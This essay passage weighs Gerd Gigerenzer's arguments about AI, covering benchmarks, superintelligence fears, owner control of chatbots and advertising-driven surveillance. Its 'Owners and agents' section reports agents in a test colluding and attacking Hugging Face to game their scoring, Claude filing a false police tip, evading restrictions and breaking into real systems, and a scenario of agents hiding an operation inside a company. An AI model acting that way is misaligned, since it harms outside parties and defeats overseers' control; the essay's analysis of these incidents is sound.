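Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, became prominent only after the book came out. Gigerenzer has since applied the same principle to them. "Large language models work by correlations between words; that's not understanding," he told El Podcast. According to the notes to the interview, translation is one of the stable tasks, but the world's instability limits progress in a way that computing power alone will not fix. He was still making this case in April 2026, when Nahai (2026), in *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction*, interviewed him about the limits of language models in an unstable world.

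His examples of machines that don't understand come mainly from image recognition. A child can recognize school buses after seeing one or a few, he told Fractal, while a neural network needs thousands of pictures and may still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. William Forbes (2024), reviewing the book in *Qualitative Research in Financial Markets*, repeats the case of a system that was shown a plane with its wing touching a highway and captioned the picture as a plane parked at an airport.

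"Correlations between words" fairly describes how these models begin their training. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both stages for the model's abilities. A model that has practised on millions of programming problems has learned from whether its programs ran, as well as from which words tend to follow which.

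It's also unclear how much the point about understanding adds. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without understanding chess in Gigerenzer's sense. If machines can do well at stable tasks without understanding, we can't predict where they will fail from their lack of understanding alone, and we have to rely on the distinction between stable and unstable worlds.

### Proofs, programs and unfamiliar games

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day.

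The principle can accommodate this because the rules of logic don't change. Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, although the number of possible moves is unlimited. It fits less well with Gigerenzer's other condition, "large amounts of data", because no one had any examples of proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof checker can partly make up for this, since each failed attempt produces new information with almost no effort and the model can try again.

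Large software rewrites are similar. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program already defined what the new one had to do, and automatic tests could compare the two. Writing software for customers who don't yet know what they want would be a harder test, and a successful rewrite is little evidence of how well a language model would do at it.

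ARC-AGI-3, a set of games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to the boundary. Players must explore each unfamiliar game to find out how it works. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the games. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, using an OpenAI program that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. In a run at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, though it used a lot of computing power.

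Such a game is stable in that its rules stay fixed, but the player does not know them at the start, and Gigerenzer's definition of uncertainty includes unknown possibilities as well as changing ones. Astra's score suggests that models can now cope with unknown possibilities, at least where exploring is safe and they can start again. It does not show how they would cope if the rules changed halfway through.

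### Judging research

Choosing which research to pursue has no fixed rules, and it may take years to learn whether a choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. That is weak evidence of any skill, because random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time, and 60% was the highest score among the models tested. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

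These results favour Gigerenzer, but the labels are experts' opinions. The experts disagree with each other in about a quarter of cases, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has a similar problem. It gives models the literature up to 2025 and scores their proposals by how closely they match what researchers published in 2026, which could penalize a good idea that nobody else had. To check for this, experts compared AI proposals with the human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, and those with ideas found in no human paper did worst.

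*rTaste* (2026) compares agents' expectations with what happened when their proposed experiments were carried out, so it doesn't rely on opinion alone. Each agent read a recent paper and proposed five cheap experiments. About three in five proposals from the four larger models were workable, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones. The agents were worse at telling which of their own proposals were good, and there was no evidence that the one they preferred was better than the one they wrote first. Gigerenzer would predict roughly this gap between producing experiments and choosing among them.

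### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and prices are among the clearest examples of uncertainty. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people for the probability of events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. It uses the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

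In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better. Models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected, by extending the trend in a straight line, that they would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026. The comparison is more than a year old and its models are well out of date, so it doesn't show who is ahead today.

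Even the 2025 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans beat algorithms under uncertainty, unless "humans" means a small group of exceptional forecasters. It is weaker evidence against Gigerenzer's narrower claim that complex algorithms do no better than simple ones. To test that claim, someone would have to compare the models with simple rules such as the recency heuristic on the same questions, as researchers did for flu.

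### Who decides what is stable?

Forbes warns of the "Texas sharpshooter", who looks accurate because he draws the target after firing. The warning is about companies that praise a model for fitting old data, but the same criticism applies to the stable-world principle if a task such as translation counts as stable only because AI turned out to be good at it.

Forbes himself reads "stable" strictly, much as Savage defined a small world. On that reading, the principle could turn out to be wrong, and neither translation nor city driving counts as stable. Gigerenzer can also point to cases where people narrowed the task beforehand. A favourable review in Publishers Weekly highlights the book's account of *Jeopardy!*, where the organizers left out kinds of question they expected IBM's Watson to get wrong. It is reasonable to call that version of the game more stable than the original, because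 the organizers made the change before the contest.

An alternative is to ask whether a computer can check the result. The table applies both tests to the tasks above.

| Task | Fixed and known rules? | Quick automatic check? | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| Rewriting a program | Yes | Mostly | Over 500,000 lines in 11 days |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Fixed, but unknown at first | Yes | 99.9% |
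| City driving | No | Partly | Far fewer injury crashes, with remote help |
| Translation | No | No | Well enough for Gigerenzer to call it a success |
| World events | No | Only afterwards | Ahead of the public in 2025, behind superforecasters |
| Judging research | No | No | Worse than experts |

Whether results can be checked automatically predicts AI's success slightly better than stability does. It accounts for the games without any argument over definitions, and it predicts some success in driving, where sensors record collisions and near misses even though no program can define good driving completely. Automatic checking also plausibly contributes to success, because it lets developers train a model on its own attempts and lets the model correct itself while it works.

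Neither test accounts for translation. No program can certify that a translation is good, but models can learn from the enormous number that people have written. This suggests that the "large amounts of data" Gigerenzer mentions may explain more than the stability he emphasizes, provided that the data can include a model's own practice. Driving also has plenty of data, while reliable verdicts on research proposals are scarce and slow.

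This explanation also came after the results, so it deserves the same suspicion. Unlike the stable-world principle, it implies that models should become much better at judging research if researchers could collect many thousands of proposals along with their outcomes, even though research would remain as unpredictable as before.

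## Why does he dismiss fears of superintelligence, and do his reasons hold?

Gigerenzer sometimes uses the stable-world principle to argue against superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental tasks. If complex algorithms work best in stable worlds, it is hard to see how one could also outdo people in wars and negotiations, in addition to chess. But in interviews he has mostly relied on other arguments, about what a neural network is, why people tell stories of superintelligence and who controls AI.

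### A faster car is still a car

In 2022, Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that a deep neural network is "basically a sophisticated version of a regression technique". Anyone who understands this, he said, will also understand that it "will never turn itself into a super intelligence". He argued that more computing power would not change this, just as a car with a million horsepower is still a car. In 2025, he told LMU that ChatGPT is "a statistical machine".

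The description is fair. Regression looks for the weights that bring a formula's predictions as close as possible to known outcomes, and training a neural network does the same with a more flexible formula. But the flexibility matters a great deal. Suppose the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A linear regression has to use a formula of the form

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂

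and the best it can do is to answer 0.5 every time. A tiny network can compute two intermediate values, replace any negative one with zero, and combine them:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 × max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Right answer | Best linear regression | Tiny network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

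Mathematicians proved around 1990 that large enough networks of this general kind can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, as closely as anyone likes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the necessary data exist. Still, it means that calling a network a regression doesn't establish a useful limit on what it can do. Any such limit would have to come from the data, the training or the unpredictability of the world, in which case Gigerenzer's argument depends entirely on the stable-world principle.

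The car analogy has a similar problem. A very fast car is still a car, but it outruns every human, just as Deep Blue was still a search program when it beat Kasparov. People who fear superintelligence are worried about what a system could do, and their worry doesn't depend on it becoming a different kind of thing.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist with whom Gigerenzer argued for decades about human rationality, took the opposite view. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from his 2022 book, Gigerenzer (2025) quotes Kahneman as saying, "I don't see any reason to set limits on what AI can do." Kahneman also recommended replacing humans with algorithms whenever possible. His statement doesn't show that AI has no limits, and models' poor record at judging research suggests that some exist for now. Even if he were right about AI's abilities, his recommendation wouldn't follow, because a society might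 want a person to answer for a decision even if a machine would make it slightly better. But Kahneman seems to be right on the narrow point that the mathematics of neural networks doesn't rule out superintelligence.

Gigerenzer's analogy, "It's still a car," is a reasonable reply to people who expect a network to become conscious once it is big enough. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on whether AI could cause a catastrophe and found that many writers treat machine consciousness as a matter of time. The reviewers object that it's unclear how better algorithmic performance would produce something of a different quality. But the analogy doesn't answer people who worry about an unconscious machine that is very good at planning.

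### Are the warnings a distraction?

Gigerenzer told LMU in August 2025 that stories of an all-powerful superintelligence are often meant to create attention and fear and "to distract us from actual problems". This is a claim about both the motives behind the stories and their effects.

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a warning more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Speakers' motives also vary. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them would presumably earn less if development slowed, so a wish to hype their employers is not the obvious explanation for why they signed.

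Gigerenzer suspects that the warnings draw attention away from what powerful companies do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspects instead that the companies want rules that would protect them. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small one can't. Gigerenzer and Sacks could each be right about some of the people involved, but those people's motives don't change how dangerous AI is.

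The claim about effects has more support. AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision-making, says it takes long-term risks seriously but argues that the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence undermines effective governance. Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that the public and politicians have limited attention, so time spent on one possible future leaves less for other things. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech.

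A speech shows that the warning reached politicians, but it doesn't show that they neglected other problems because of it. One of the review's own examples, California's bill SB 1047, suggests the opposite. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the language of catastrophe, but it would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on large AI companies. Someone who thinks those companies are the real danger could reasonably have supported it.

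### How good are the arguments for existential risk?

The review is better evidence for a different part of Gigerenzer's case, his complaint that people make large claims about AI with little support. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024 and found 233 records, 188 after removing duplicates. After reading the abstracts and then the papers, they kept 81 that dealt mainly with AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

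They found that the papers seldom defined artificial general intelligence clearly, and that many assigned precise numbers to events nobody knows how to predict. One paper put the probability of such an AI within a few years at 5%, and another argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Gigerenzer has good reason to object to such numbers, because by his definition these events involve uncertainty, not risk.

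Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure. One exception is by Leggett, who argues that humanity has already built something like an uncontrolled superintelligence, the "corporate market machine", which manipulates people to earn a return on capital. That is quite close to Gigerenzer's own view. Another exception is by Thorstad, who argues that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence do not account for physical limits and the falling productivity of research.

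Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. That conclusion goes further than their method allows. They read the papers for rhetoric and hidden assumptions, and they mostly report that "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" had a given fault, without giving numbers. The databases they used also leave out much of the technical work on AI safety, which often appears as preprints or company reports. The reviewers acknowledge that their sources don't cover every publication or view. Even a badly argued paper can have a true conclusion. The review gives readers good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of extinction, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

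The search is also more than two years old. In the meantime, agents have provided some evidence about control that doesn't depend on speculation.

### Owners and agents

In the same interview with LMU, Gigerenzer said the real danger comes not from AI but from "the ultrarich billionaires who control it". His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had claimed that a genocide of white people was taking place in South Africa. When users asked Grok about this, its answers contradicted him on the basis of public statistics. The next day, Gigerenzer says, it gave the opposite answer.

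This is a good example of the danger that someone with access to a chatbot can change overnight what it tells millions of people, most of whom will never know. The reversal alone doesn't show who made or ordered the change, but the public had no say in it.

It doesn't follow that AI itself is harmless. Gigerenzer assumes that its owners control it, but several incidents in 2026 showed that their control is incomplete.

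In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which many AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated with each other. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined even though they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

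The behaviour Anthropic reported in October was much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction on data. In one case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and most involved "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

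Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from a false murder tip. So the danger can't come only from what owners intend. A company may have too much power over what its chatbot tells the public and still not have enough control over what its agents do in a test.

These cases don't show that superintelligence is near, or that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Human mistakes also played a large part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude broke into real systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. The METR investigation also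 has limits. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Even people who know the details disagree about what the July attack means. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, sees it as a major warning. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Newer models might then join and help conceal it until the agents controlled the company. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and communicating and hiding information happened to be useful.

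The simpler explanation fits the agents' interest in the scoring, but it does not easily explain Cotra's observation that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. However, the 50% figure has no stated method behind it and is the kind of number Bareis and colleagues warn about. Fersen (2026), in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht*, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems lack the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control, although the relevant abilities are improving.

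Gigerenzer could reply that owners are still responsible, because they decide how to isolate their agents and how many to run at once. That is fair, and it supports regulating the companies. But well-meaning owners could have the same trouble with their agents as greedy ones, so replacing the billionaires wouldn't be enough.

### The coffeehouse with microphones

Gigerenzer thinks fear of superintelligence distracts us from problems that begin with advertising. In his interview with Behavioral Scientist, he asks readers to imagine a coffeehouse that gives away its coffee. Everyone goes there, and the other coffeehouses go bankrupt. The coffeehouse's customers are advertisers, and the product it sells them is its visitors. Microphones on the tables and cameras on the walls record every conversation, and salespeople keep interrupting with personalized offers.

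He says Meta gets 97% of its revenue from advertising. Personalized advertising rewards a company for collecting as much data as possible and for keeping people on its site longer than they intended. He adds that the data broker Acxiom says it has up to 3,000 data points on each of about 50 million Germans.

Gigerenzer thinks George Orwell's *1984*, where the state at first has to force people to behave, is the wrong comparison, because the people in the coffeehouse are mostly enjoying themselves. He prefers to draw on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that external rewards and punishments control what people do, and that freedom is an illusion. A reward that comes only sometimes, and unpredictably, produces more persistent behaviour than one that comes every time. A person who posts a photo may find ten likes on the next visit, or none, and so keeps checking. Gigerenzer told LMU that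 social media companies are conditioning "a whole generation" in this way.

He sees a more complete version of Skinner's ideas in China's experiments with social credit. In 2022, he said about 44 cities were testing scores that could combine a person's debts, purchases, criminal record and political searches. A high score might bring faster hospital treatment, and a low one could stop someone from buying a plane ticket. He thinks Western companies already hold enough data to build something similar.

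Gigerenzer says that algorithms are bad at predicting human behaviour, but he also fears that they can control it. Both claims can be true if control requires less accurate prediction than it seems to. A video site can show someone a video, measure how long they watch, and try another, without knowing whether they will divorce or commit a crime. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist that about 75% of videos watched on YouTube come from recommendations, although that figure doesn't show how many of those viewers would have preferred something else.

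Even an algorithm that predicts badly can have power if people obey it. Gigerenzer uses the term "technological paternalism" for government by algorithms, in which companies and states record what people do and tell them what to do. He writes in *From the Page* that it "doesn't need to peddle the fiction of a superintelligence". He quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who hoped that users would ask Google what job to take. If they followed its advice, Google would shape their careers even if it didn't know the right answer.

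He worries most that people will stop using their own judgment. "The problem isn't AI—it's the dumbing-down of people," he told El Podcast. In an April 2026 conversation with Nahai, he was still discussing technological paternalism and the influence of "tech oligarchs."

Gigerenzer is open to his own criticism. In the excerpt, he makes fun of doctors who thought train passengers would suffocate, and of people who feared that too much radio would harm children. His fear that social media is conditioning a generation sounds rather like the worry about radio. He has a partial defence, because he blames the business model and not the technology, and a radio could not record its listeners or adapt to each of them. But in the interviews, he gives a plausible mechanism for the harm and very little measurement of it.

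### Paying for the coffee

Gigerenzer's first remedy is education. He and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute call it "boosting", which means giving people the skills to make informed choices themselves. He rejects the alternative, nudging, where someone else designs the options to steer people towards a particular choice.

For example, he told LMU that Musk had claimed 79% of asylum applicants took holidays in their home countries. The figure described immigrants who had settled in Sweden at any time in the previous eight decades, most of them in the 1970s, not asylum applicants. Someone with basic statistical training would know to ask which people a percentage describes. That skill would also help with a chatbot that changes its answer overnight, but only if the person thinks to check, and few people have time to check everything they read.

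Transparent algorithms would make checking easier. The bail rule is a good example, since a defendant can add up the points and dispute a mistake. A language model is much harder to make transparent, because an ordinary user could not tell from billions of published weights why it gave a particular answer. A company could still publish the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, along with every change to them. This would make some overnight reversals easier to explain, but it would not reveal everything, because training also shapes the answers.

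Gigerenzer proposes that users pay for social media with money. He argues that companies would then no longer need to record users for advertisers or keep them scrolling, and that the services would probably become "more social and relaxed again".

Payment would remove one incentive, but two of Gigerenzer's examples suggest that it wouldn't be enough. He warns that smart televisions may record conversations in the living room, and that Hello Barbie, a talking doll made by Mattel, recorded what children told it so that companies could market products to them. Families had paid for both products, but a company can charge its customers and still sell their data unless the law or a competitor stops it.

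Payment would also do little about Grok, because an owner can change the answers that paying users get as easily as anyone else's. None of these remedies would have protected the Philadelphia police from a false tip, because the police were not using the AI that sent it.
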